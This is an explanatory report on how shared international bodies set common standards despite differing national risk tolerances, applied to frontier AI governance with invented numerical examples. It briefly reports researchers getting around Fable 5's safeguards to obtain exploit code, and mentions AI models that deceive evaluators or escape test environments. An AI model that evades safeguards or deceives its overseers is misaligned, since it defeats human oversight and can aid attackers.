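# How shared international bodies set common standards when governments differ in risk tolerance

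## Why governments accept different levels of risk, and what a shared body can do about it

Governments that face the same hazard sometimes give part of the work of controlling it to a shared international body. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the food and health agencies of the United Nations run jointly, writes food standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes standards for civil aviation, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets minimum capital levels for banks. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed on schedules for ending the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The governments involved began with different tolerances for risk, and mostly they still differ.

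Governments are now arguing over whether to build something similar for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a mainly Chinese writing group. Four months later, President Trump told a summit of Pacific economies that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

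### Assessment and tolerance

Risk assessment estimates how likely a harm is and how large it would be. Risk tolerance is the amount of assessed risk a government is willing to accept. Evidence can show that an assessment is wrong, but no experiment can refute a government's risk tolerance, because it is a choice. Critics can still point out that it fits badly with other choices the same government has made.

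For a harm of a given size, a government approves a product if *p*, the estimated probability of the harm in a year, is no higher than *t*, the highest probability the government will accept. Otherwise it refuses the product. When one government approves a product and its neighbour refuses it, we cannot tell from the decisions alone whether they disagree about *p*, *t*, or both.

The remedy depends on the answer. More testing can close a gap in *p* but not a gap in *t*. It may still make a gap in *t* harmless for a particular product, if the risk turns out to be so small that even the strictest government accepts it or so large that no government does. In practice the two gaps are harder to distinguish than the definitions suggest, because officials who already want a product banned have a motive to read thin evidence as alarming, and officials who want it sold have a motive to read it as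 reassuring.

### Where the differences come from

The most obvious reason governments differ is that they estimate the risk differently. The European Union bans beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, while American regulators allow it. In 1999 an EU scientific committee judged one of the hormones, oestradiol-17β, to be a carcinogen and could not identify a safe level. American regulators held that the residues in meat were too small to matter. The stated disagreement is about the probability of harm, *p*, although American officials also argued that the ban was a disguised restriction on trade.

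Governments also put different weight on rare, very large losses. In expected value, a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million lives equals the certain loss of one life. Some governments treat the two as equivalent, while others regard the first as much worse, particularly when the damage would be irreversible. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Germany's Reactor Safety Commission found German plants better protected against flooding and loss of power than the Fukushima plant. The government decided to close them all anyway, and the last three stopped in April 2023. France kept most of its reactors running after the same accident. A worse assessment of German reactors can't easily explain the German decision; the accident seems to have changed how much residual risk the government would accept.

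A third reason is that some countries benefit more from AI than others. A country that hosts the leading developers gives up more profit and strategic advantage by delaying a model than a country that only buys the service. When Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September 2026 to alert each other to serious AI incidents, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Countries that buy the service are not always stricter, however. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes website opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, says that India and many countries of the Global South judge AI governance largely by who gets access to frontier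 models and on what conditions.

Governments also differ in how exposed they are to harm that starts abroad. In the 1970s and 1980s, sulphur from power stations in Britain and continental Europe acidified lakes in Norway and Sweden, which had no legal power to stop it. The Nordic governments pressed for an international agreement, and one reached in 1985 required a 30 percent cut in sulphur emissions. Britain, which sent out more of the pollution than it received, declined to sign. A government without large AI developers is in roughly the position Norway was in. The home jurisdiction, meaning the government on whose territory a developer builds its models, can inspect and restrict that developer directly. Other governments share the consequences if a model causes harm across borders, but they have to bargain for influence over how the developer is regulated.

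### The American, European and Chinese approaches

The European Union's AI Act is binding legislation. Since August 2025, it has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models, with more for the most capable models because of the systemic risk they may carry. China's binding rules mainly apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that such a company may have to pass a security assessment before launch, and that regulators can inspect its training data and algorithms. China's newer AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 covers models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, but it is guidance and gives no outside evaluator a legal right to follow a model through training. In the United States, the federal approach is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, published in the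 Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a framework through which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. In September 2026, six companies also signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the agreement carries no penalties and names no agency to supervise it.

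American policy may change. Keith (2026) reported in December, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that states are legislating without a comprehensive federal law in place. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, described a House bill under revision that would add disclosure and audit requirements when AI systems help build new models.

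These rules are weak evidence for ranking the three governments by risk tolerance, with the United States as the most permissive. A voluntary scheme could reflect a high tolerance, but it could equally reflect a low estimate of the danger, confidence in the companies, or a legislature that has not managed to pass anything. Neither the American order nor the European act states what probability of catastrophe the government would accept. The World Internet Conference report describes the likelihood of catastrophic AI risks as uncertain and sets no numerical thresholds for urgency or consequences.

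The governments do worry about similar things. The opinion piece that GCSP republished lists cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. It calls these risks undisputed, which is too strong because it also describes loss of control as the most debated of the four. Listing a danger also doesn't show how probable a government thinks it is. In Shenzhen in November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state agency Xinhua, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cited. Two leaders can agree on that while holding very different values of *p* and *t*.

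Strategic competition also makes it harder to compare governments' risk tolerance. Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies during training, with checkpoints that activate when a model shows specified dangerous capabilities. He paired the plan with measures to block chip sales to China and preserve the American lead. Zhao expects Beijing to consider the safety benefit and the competitive disadvantage together, and he declined to put percentages on how much of the difference between the two countries comes from regulatory design and how much from their positions in the race. His caution seems right. Observers can compare when each government is able to examine a model and whether it can compel the developer to cooperate, but they cannot yet infer a government's risk tolerance from its laws.

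### The jobs a shared body can do

A shared body can summarise science, test products, set standards or check compliance. Proposals for an international AI institution often combine these jobs, although each requires governments to give up something different. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposed models, sorts the possible functions into seven groups, including scientific consensus-building, norm-setting, policy coordination and enforcement. It does not give testing its own group, but testing should be treated separately because a government may accept a common test while rejecting any common rule about what to do with the result.

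Summarising science means collecting existing research and stating where experts agree and disagree. The standard model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which aims to inform policy without prescribing it. For AI, a scientific panel under the United Nations published a preliminary report in July 2026. This job concerns only *p*, so it is the least threatening to national authority, but *International AI Institutions* collects serious doubts about whether the IPCC model transfers well to AI. Almost two decades of multilateral assessments preceded the IPCC. Climate researchers also have rich data on mechanisms they understand fairly well, whereas researchers who study digital technologies often cannot get the data they need from companies. *International AI Institutions* warns that, without decisive evidence, a panel might increase disputes among AI researchers instead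 of settling them.

Testing produces new evidence about a particular product. An evaluator gives a model tasks, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and reports what it can do. Government institutes already run some tests jointly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The tester needs access to the model, ideally before release, but national security is an obstacle. Under the American order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified benchmarks of their cyber capabilities. A shared tester would have to obtain those benchmarks or do without them. Even with a perfect capability test, estimating the probability of a catastrophe requires assumptions about attackers, defences and how people will use the model.

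Setting a common standard requires a judgment about how much risk to accept. When the Basel Committee chooses a minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, for example, it in effect decides how much risk of bank failure its members will tolerate. Evidence can inform that decision but cannot settle it, so governments with different tolerances have to bargain, and the result depends partly on the voting rule. A common standard can still let more cautious governments go further if it is a minimum that every member must meet and any member may exceed.

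Checking compliance means finding out whether governments or companies do what they promised. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that states are not diverting declared nuclear material to weapons. ICAO audits how well states supervise aviation safety. Checking matters most to a cautious government that fears being the only one to keep its word. It is separate from punishment, since an inspector may have the power to report a breach but not to penalise it. The White House accord provides for no public checking or punishment. Companies choose their own auditors, and no agency supervises the result.

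One institution can hold several of these jobs, as the IAEA does by combining nuclear inspection with the promotion of peaceful nuclear technology. But governments can accept one job without the others, as current American policy seems to illustrate. On 10 November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. Nine days later, Trump rejected "globalist regulation". The two positions are compatible if Washington will compare test methods but will not let an outside body decide which models may go on sale. An exchange between two governments is well short of a shared tester, and neither statement commits Washington to one.

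### Governments A to E

The five governments below and all their figures are invented to illustrate the distinction. Each government is deciding whether to allow the same AI model. The example assumes that all five mean the same thing by a catastrophe, which real governments might not.

Five governments tolerate different yearly probabilities of a catastrophe from the model: 0.01 percent for A, 0.05 percent for B, 0.1 percent for C, 0.5 percent for D and 1 percent for E. E's limit is a hundred times A's. If the yearly risk stayed constant, E's limit would mean one catastrophe every hundred years on average, and A's would mean one every ten thousand years.

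The five governments send the model to a shared evaluator, whose central estimate of the risk is 0.2 percent a year. The evaluator gives a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 0.04 and 0.8 percent and, if it splits the remainder evenly, a 5 percent chance that it is higher. All five governments fully accept this assessment, but they still have to decide which number to compare with their tolerance.

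| Government (invented) | Tolerance, percent a year | Decision on lower bound, 0.04 | Decision on central estimate, 0.2 | Decision on upper bound, 0.8 |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| B | 0.05 | Approves | Refuses | Refuses |
| C | 0.1 | Approves | Refuses | Refuses |
| D | 0.5 | Approves | Approves | Refuses |
| E | 1 | Approves | Approves | Approves |

If every government uses the central estimate, D and E approve. If they all use the upper bound, only E approves, and if they all use the lower bound, all but A approve. A refuses and E approves in every case, but B, C and D can each go either way on the same evidence, depending on which estimate they use. How a government treats uncertainty is therefore part of its risk tolerance, and a government that announces a limit of "0.5 percent" has not fully stated its policy unless it also says which estimate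 it will compare with that limit.

No way of making this choice is neutral. A government that cared only about expected loss would take the average of all the values the evaluator considers possible, weighted by their plausibility. The interval reaches much further above 0.2 percent than below it, which raises the average. If the uncertainty follows a log-normal curve (a common assumption for quantities that may be wrong by a multiple), a curve fitted to the two bounds has an average of about 0.27 percent, and D and E would still approve. On the same curve, though, there is a roughly 13 percent chance that the model's true risk exceeds D's limit of 0.5 percent. D could reasonably accept or refuse that chance under its stated tolerance.

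The shared estimate can also change a government's decision without changing its tolerance for risk. Suppose C's own scientists had put the risk at 0.08 percent. C would have approved the model based on that figure, but would refuse it after adopting the shared central estimate of 0.2 percent.

Further testing can resolve only part of the disagreement. Suppose it narrows the interval to between 0.15 and 0.3 percent. D and E would now approve the model on either bound, and A, B and C would refuse it on either, so the choice of bound would no longer affect the decision on this model. The five governments would still split three to two because they disagree about how much risk to accept, which the evaluator can't resolve with more tests.

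## When one strict government makes a common standard unnecessary

Negotiating an international standard takes years, so governments should first ask whether they need one. In the invented example above, government A refuses the model and E approves it, whichever estimate they use. But if the developer earns much of its income in A, or has its headquarters there, A's refusal could determine what people in E can buy, and E would get a stricter product than it asked for without signing an agreement.

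A strict government can make a common standard unnecessary in three ways. It can set conditions for selling in its market, which may lead companies to change the product they sell everywhere. It can give orders to a developer on its territory. It can also publish its test results, which other governments can act on.

### How one market's rules spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who named the "Brussels effect", argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the European Union was the only jurisdiction able to set standards for much of the world on its own, in fields from antitrust and privacy to health and the environment. Columbia Law School's summary of her article contrasts this with governments agreeing on a rule together and with one government imposing a rule by threatening sanctions. In the Brussels effect, companies apply the rule abroad because it suits them commercially.

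Bradford's theory has five conditions. The market has to be large enough that companies won't give it up. The government needs the expertise and staff to write and enforce rules. It also needs the political will to make them stricter than rules elsewhere, because otherwise companies already comply. The rule must target something that can't move away, such as European consumers, rather than capital, which investors can take to another country. Finally, it must be difficult or expensive to make a separate version for the strict market.

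The usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* (Crum, 2025) reports that Apple and Google adopted its standards for their worldwide business. Bradford calls this a de facto effect, since companies changed their behaviour while foreign law stayed the same. The GDPR also inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil, which is a de jure effect. But the spread was incomplete. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a count in which 58 percent of popular websites gave American users both the right to erase their data and the right to move it elsewhere. The other 42 percent evidently treated Americans differently from EU users.

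### The developer's choice in numbers

A company facing a strict new rule first decides whether to stay in the market. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or keep a second version for other countries. All the figures below are invented.

Suppose a developer earns 20 in the strict market and 60 elsewhere. Complying costs 5. Keeping a second version costs another 8, because the developer must maintain and test two products. Selling the compliant version elsewhere lowers earnings there by 3, because some customers dislike the restrictions. Worldwide compliance then yields 20 + 60 − 5 − 3 = 72. Two versions yield 20 + 60 − 5 − 8 = 67, and leaving the strict market yields 60. The developer therefore complies everywhere, so customers abroad get the stricter product.

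| Invented case | Comply worldwide | Two versions | Leave | Developer's choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Compliance costs 5, loss elsewhere 3 | 72 | 67 | 60 | Comply worldwide |
| Compliance costs 5, loss elsewhere 12 | 63 | 67 | 60 | Two versions |
| Compliance costs 25, loss elsewhere 12 | 43 | 47 | 60 | Leave |

Let *S* be the developer's earnings in the strict market, *c* the cost of compliance, *d* the cost of a second version and *l* the loss elsewhere from selling only one. The developer stays in the strict market if *S* is greater than *c* plus the smaller of *d* and *l*. If it stays, it sells one version when *l* is less than *d* and two when *l* is greater.

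The size of the strict market and the cost of compliance affect only whether the developer stays, not whether it sells one version or two. If the strict market in the last row doubled to 40, the developer would earn 63 from worldwide compliance, 67 from two versions and still 60 from leaving. It would return with two versions, and customers elsewhere would get no extra protection. A large market is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the Brussels effect.

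Growth in other markets can also end the effect. A loss of 3 on earnings of 60 there is 5 percent. If those earnings grew to 200 and the loss stayed at 5 percent, the developer would lose 10, more than the 8 it costs to keep a second version. It would then split its product, even though neither the rule nor the strict market had changed.

The cost of making a second version of a frontier AI product depends on which stage of development the rule covers. Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "early forking" for changes that a company must make early in development. If a government restricted training data, a company that wanted two versions might have to train two models, which is very expensive. Splitting a product is much cheaper when the rule covers only the filters around a finished model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic released one underlying model as two products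 in June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for cyber defence. If a company can vary safeguards by customer, it can probably vary them by country too.

We should expect duties to test and document a model to spread abroad more easily than limits on what it may do for customers. Once a developer has assessed its model's ability to help with a cyberattack to satisfy European regulators, it has the result for every other market too, and discarding it would not make the model cheaper. Siegmann and Anderljung similarly thought that the AI Act's requirements on risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity were particularly likely to change products abroad, while outright prohibitions were generally unlikely to.

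### What Europe's AI rules have changed abroad

While the AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that parts of it would have both de facto and de jure effects. They thought the most likely candidates were products the proposal classed as "high-risk", such as medical devices and some systems for managing workers, which the Commission estimated at 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market. They thought general-purpose models might also be affected, depending on whether the final act covered them and whether compliance required early forking. They expected some smaller jurisdictions to copy the act and thought China was more likely to do so than the United States. They considered a direct effect on American federal law much less likely.

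Crum was more sceptical. He argued that privacy regulators could build on older law, whereas AI regulators face a technology whose risks are still deeply uncertain and whose market may not settle around a few large companies. He also found the act procedural and open-ended, which gives other countries less of a finished rule to copy. He expected governments to watch one another's experiments and borrow selectively, although he was forecasting, as Siegmann and Anderljung were.

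Few legislatures had followed the EU by 2025, according to a survey by Anda Bologa of CEPA, a Washington think tank. Peru had passed laws modelled on the EU's, and Norway, which adopts many EU laws as a member of the European Economic Area, was incorporating the act. Brazil's bill had passed the senate but not the lower house. Bologa also listed Canada as drafting a similar law, but its bill had died when parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Britain, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Switzerland chose lighter approaches. South Korea borrowed the language of risk and transparency but capped fines at 30 million won, about €21,000, whereas the EU can fine some offenders up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

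California may be a partial exception. Its law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety protocols, according to eTrade for all, a trade information site led by the United Nations. Siegmann and Anderljung had named California as the most likely route for European ideas into American law. They also warned that a similar law abroad may simply be a response to the same problem. California's legislators had their own reasons to act, since most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in the state.

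The evidence about companies is also thin. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that providers of language models still used the GDPR's terms in their privacy policies, while the AI Act had left only "faint traces". Only Mistral, a French company, mentioned the act explicitly, and it did so in a supplementary document. But the act is mostly about things other than privacy, so privacy policies are a poor place to look for its effects. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is more relevant. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. The signatories had already published safety policies of their own, so their signatures don't show how much the act changed their conduct.

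GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* offers the best evidence on whether developers hold products back. GovAI is a research organisation in Britain, and Anderljung was its head of policy when he made the 2022 prediction. It collected 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compared release dates in the United States, the EU and the UK, then used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each delay or absence.

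They found that companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. They tentatively attributed 56 of 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. (The 68 cases appear to count a model twice if it was late in both places, since 11 and 7 percent of 375 releases add up to about 67.) Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, particularly for training on personal data, and models that handled images, audio or video faced more trouble than text models. Meta held back about 26 percent of its releases in the EU.

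The most capable models mostly arrived on time, although news reports, including Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, described these as delays to advanced models. The sample includes every release by the four companies that GovAI could identify. GovAI found only one case in which Europeans had to wait for the model that then ranked highest on a widely used index of capabilities. The web application for that model, Claude 3 Opus, reached the EU 71 days late, although developers there could use the model through a programming interface at the same time as Americans. The UK never waited for a top-ranked model. GovAI found no publicly released model that was delayed or withheld in either the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026.

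These results show that companies sometimes choose the second or third column of the table above. A company that delays a release is temporarily leaving the market. The results can't show how often companies chose the first column, because a model released everywhere on the same day might comply with European rules worldwide, have a separate European version, or face no European rule that required a change. It is also uncertain how many of the delays were caused by regulation, because GovAI relied on public sources, in which companies have a motive to blame regulators for delays they would have made anyway. The study has not been formally peer reviewed.

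GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any of the delays. The act's duties on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. According to Figueiredo (2026), writing for the legal news service MLex, the researchers cautioned that enforcement might create barriers later. The comparison with Britain suggests that the text of a law matters less than its enforcement. Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, but the EU had more delays, which GovAI attributes to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models.

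The EU has since postponed the rules that Siegmann and Anderljung thought most likely to spread. According to *Artificial Intelligence Monitor* (2026), a political agreement of 7 May 2026 moved the deadlines for high-risk systems from August 2026 and August 2027 to December 2027 and August 2028, but kept the core duties on general-purpose models. The 2022 prediction about high-risk products is therefore still largely untested. Relying on one government to regulate for everyone also has a weakness, since countries that counted on the European rules had no vote on whether to postpone them.

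### Orders from the home government

The developer's home jurisdiction can act much faster because it can order the developer to stop and punish it for refusing, without having to make compliance profitable. If the developer runs the model on servers it controls and sells access over the internet, one order can remove the model from every country at once.

The United States did this in June 2026 with an export-control directive to Anthropic. The company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both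 models off for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. In its own tests, less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. It still trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but made the model refuse harmless requests more often. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the order was proportionate.

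On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company that it no longer needed a licence to export the models, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

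The home government's directive led to a worldwide shutdown in one evening because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in time. The directive barred only foreigners, and the law would have let the company go on serving Americans. Developers may be able to separate the two groups next time. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. With such checks in place, the same order would leave the model running in the United States and cut off everyone else. It would prevent misuse by foreigners abroad, but foreign governments would gain no protection from misuse by Americans, and their own companies would lose the product.

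Other governments also had no say in the decision. Given their tolerances in the invented example, D and E might well have wanted to keep a model that a stricter home government withdrew, and A might have wanted to keep it off the market after the home government restored it. Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said the suspension had affected customers in both countries and raised the question of technological sovereignty, according to am.ee's Estonian report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*. GovAI's researchers now think that American security concerns may limit European access more than European regulation does.

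The order appears to have been the first American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It shows that a home government can withdraw a hosted model faster than any international body is likely to, though we can't tell from one case how often the government would use the power, or against which dangers. But a cautious government abroad doesn't hold this power, and the home government will use it according to a different risk tolerance.

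### Relying on another regulator's findings

The strict government has less to do under the third route. It only has to test a product and publish its findings, which other governments then use in place of their own tests. Small countries regularly do this with medicines. Singapore's regulator, for example, offers a shorter review for a drug already approved by at least two foreign agencies from a set list. The reliance is one-sided, unlike mutual recognition, in which governments agree to accept each other's approvals.

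An approval from a strict regulator is more useful to other governments than a refusal. Suppose A, one of the five invented governments, tests a new model and approves it. A accepts a yearly risk of at most 0.01 percent, and the other four have higher limits. If they trust A's work and expect the model to carry the same risk in their own countries, they can approve it too. If A refuses, they learn only that the risk is above 0.01 percent. It might be 0.02 percent, which B, C, D and E would all accept, or 2 percent, which none of them would. To use a refusal, they need A's estimate of the risk and its margin of error, because copying the refusal would mean adopting A's tolerance as well as relying on its evidence.

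Relying on another country's regulator also spreads that regulator's mistakes. The American aviation regulator certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and other countries' regulators largely accepted its findings. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the EU did so on 12 March, a day before the United States. European regulators reviewed the design themselves before letting the aircraft fly again in 2021. They had trusted the American regulator's strong reputation without examining closely enough whether its checks on this aircraft justified that trust.

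For frontier AI, other governments would often have little to rely on. Anthropic says the American government and the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Three days after the release, the American government ordered the model's suspension without explaining why. A foreign official who relied on American judgment would have had good reason to approve the model on Tuesday and withdraw it on Friday, without being able to find out what had changed. Other governments also can't use the National Security Agency's classified benchmarks unless Washington shares them.

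### When strictness in one place is enough

In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer drew a distinction that helps sort these cases. In a best-shot problem, the largest single effort determines how well everyone does. His example was a group of defenders firing at an incoming missile that only one of them needs to hit. In a weakest-link problem, the smallest effort determines the outcome. If each landowner on a low island builds the dike along their own stretch of coast, the sea comes in over the lowest dike, however high the others are. Scott Barrett later applied the distinction to international cooperation. One country could deflect an asteroid for everybody, but eradicating smallpox required every country to succeed, because the disease could spread around the world again from the last country that had it.

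The level of protection depends on the country that makes the most effort in a best-shot problem, and on the one that makes the least in a weakest-link problem. Developing a good test for dangerous capabilities is close to a best-shot problem, because one country can do the research and publish the method for all. A strict government can make a common effort unnecessary in this case if it is willing to pay for the research and share the results. Keeping a dangerous model away from criminals is closer to a weakest-link problem, because criminals need only one capable model with poor safeguards, from any country.

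The invented governments can show how much the least strict one matters. Suppose each of the five hosts one developer, whose model carries exactly the yearly risk that its government tolerates, and suppose a catastrophe from any of the models would harm everyone. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 1.65 percent. If A, B and C eliminated their developers' risk, the total would fall only to about 1.5 percent. If E tightened its limit from 1 percent to D's 0.5 percent, the total would fall to about 1.16 percent. Every developer adds to the total, so this isn't a pure weakest-link problem, but a cautious government would gain more from E halving its limit than from eliminating its own developer's risk.

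How many governments' rules matter depends on where the capable developers are. If only one country has developers that can build a dangerous model, strict rules there may be enough to protect everyone. That changes when a second country catches up, or if the danger comes from models that the strict government's rules don't cover, and some important models aren't covered.

A rule about market access gives a foreign government leverage only over products the developer wants to sell there. If a developer uses a model only internally, such as for its own research, there is no sale to refuse. The AI Act's duties mostly apply to models placed on the European market, and its preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes, provided those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Europe also has no sale to attach conditions to if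 a developer offers a model only to selected American organisations. A home government can act before any sale. The June directive, for example, applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, although it left American staff free to use the models.

Open-weight models are even harder to control. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because it had kept the weights. If it had published them, the directive could have stopped the company from distributing them further but could not have recalled copies already on other people's computers. Restricting sales works little better. Meta's licence for its multimodal Llama 4 models withheld permission from people and companies based in the EU. This kept law-abiding European businesses from building on the models,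 but it did not stop anyone elsewhere from using the same files against a European target.

CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that restraint by companies with closed models works only until open models catch up, after which users can run them without the safeguards. It adds that open models come overwhelmingly from American and Chinese developers, so Europe has very little influence over them. The argument depends heavily on how far open models trail. If they trail by a year, a strict home government can at least give hospitals and banks a year to repair the vulnerabilities that the closed model can find. This delay is useful, but the home government can extend it only if it also controls the developers who are catching up.

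Some of those developers are in China, where neither Washington nor Brussels can order them to stop. European market rules also have limited force there. When Siegmann and Anderljung studied the dominant Chinese technology companies, most didn't operate abroad, and those that did tended to have separate products for foreign markets already. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* reports that as the American ban on Fable 5 ended, a Chinese model matched a leading American one on important cybersecurity benchmarks. If Anthropic's tests were right about Kimi K2.7, the capability that prompted the American order had been available from a Chinese developer throughout the 18 days.

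## Agreeing on measurements while each government keeps its own threshold

A government that cannot order a foreign developer to stop or attach conditions to a sale may still want a reliable account of what the developer's models can do. Several governments can commission that account together. Each then decides for itself by comparing the result with its own risk tolerance, so they share an estimate of *p* but keep separate values of *t*. This is the least demanding form of cooperation, because no government has to change how much risk it accepts.

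A shared assessment saves governments from repeating expensive tests. It also helps them find out why they disagree. If two governments accept the same estimate but only one approves the product, they can stop arguing about the evidence.

### How food regulators divide the work

The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) assesses additives for the Codex Alimentarius Commission, whose members are governments. FAO and WHO, the UN's food and health agencies, invite the scientists who make up JECFA.

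JECFA's main product is the acceptable daily intake. WHO's *Principles for Risk Assessment of Chemicals in Food*, the manual for this work, defines it as an estimate of how much of a chemical a person can consume every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk to health. WHO treats such assessments as a scientific basis for decisions about control measures and leaves those decisions to risk managers. For international food standards, the risk manager is the commission.

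To calculate an acceptable intake, JECFA looks for the highest dose that caused no observed harm, usually in animals, and divides it by a safety factor, usually 100. It then estimates how much of the substance people eat and compares the two figures. JECFA's *Summary and Conclusions* (2026), from a June meeting in Nanjing, covers polysorbates, which keep oil and water mixed in foods such as ice cream. In two long-term studies, rats showed no harm at the highest dose tested, 2,500 milligrams a day per kilogram of body weight. Dividing by 100 gives an acceptable intake of up to 25 milligrams per kilogram, or 1,500 milligrams a day for a 60-kilogram adult. The highest estimate of what people eat was 24.5 milligrams per kilogram, for children in Europe, so JECFA found no safety concern.

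Codex uses JECFA's assessments to set maximum levels for particular foods, which involves choices that go beyond toxicology. JECFA set a temporary acceptable daily intake of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for the sweet component of monk fruit extract. Children might consume up to 38 milligrams per kilogram under the uses Codex was considering, so JECFA reported a potential safety concern and left the remedy to Codex. Codex could cut every proposed level to a quarter, which would bring the estimate down to 9.5. It could also allow the sweetener in fewer foods, or wait for a better estimate of consumption. Each option puts the cost on different producers. Codex members decide such questions by consensus or occasionally by vote. National governments still write their own food laws, although trade law gives them a reason to follow Codex.

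A government may also reject the shared assessment itself. The European Union banned the white colouring titanium dioxide from food in 2022, after its own scientific agency could not rule out that the additive damages genes. The following year JECFA reaffirmed that the additive needed no numerical limit (Henderson, 2023, *FAO/WHO Assess Safety of Titanium Dioxide, 21 Other Food Additives*). Because the two conclusions came from different assessors, the gap between them doesn't show how much more cautious the EU was than other governments.

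### The judgement inside the safety factor

The value judgement is clearest in the factor of 100. IACM, a trade association for makers of food colours, explains it as a factor of 10 in case people are more sensitive than the test animals, multiplied by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. Biology supports a margin, but no experiment shows that each part should be exactly 10 for every chemical. For polysorbates, a slightly larger factor would have changed the result. Dividing 2,500 by 24.5 gives about 102, so any factor above that would have put the acceptable intake below the highest estimated intake for European children.

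JECFA sometimes departs from its usual safety factor of 100. For the sweetener neohesperidin dihydrochalcone, it doubled the factor to 200 while it waits for a reproduction study, which gave a limit of 3.8 (760 / 200). For phosphates, it used a much smaller factor. It took the lowest dose that harmed rats' kidneys, 910 milligrams per kilogram, and divided it by 4 for differences between and within species, then by 3 because it was starting from a harmful dose. The result, 76, supported keeping the existing limit of 70. Using the usual 100 instead of 4 would have given a limit of about 3, far below the 50 or so milligrams per kilogram that young infants need of phosphorus, an essential nutrient.

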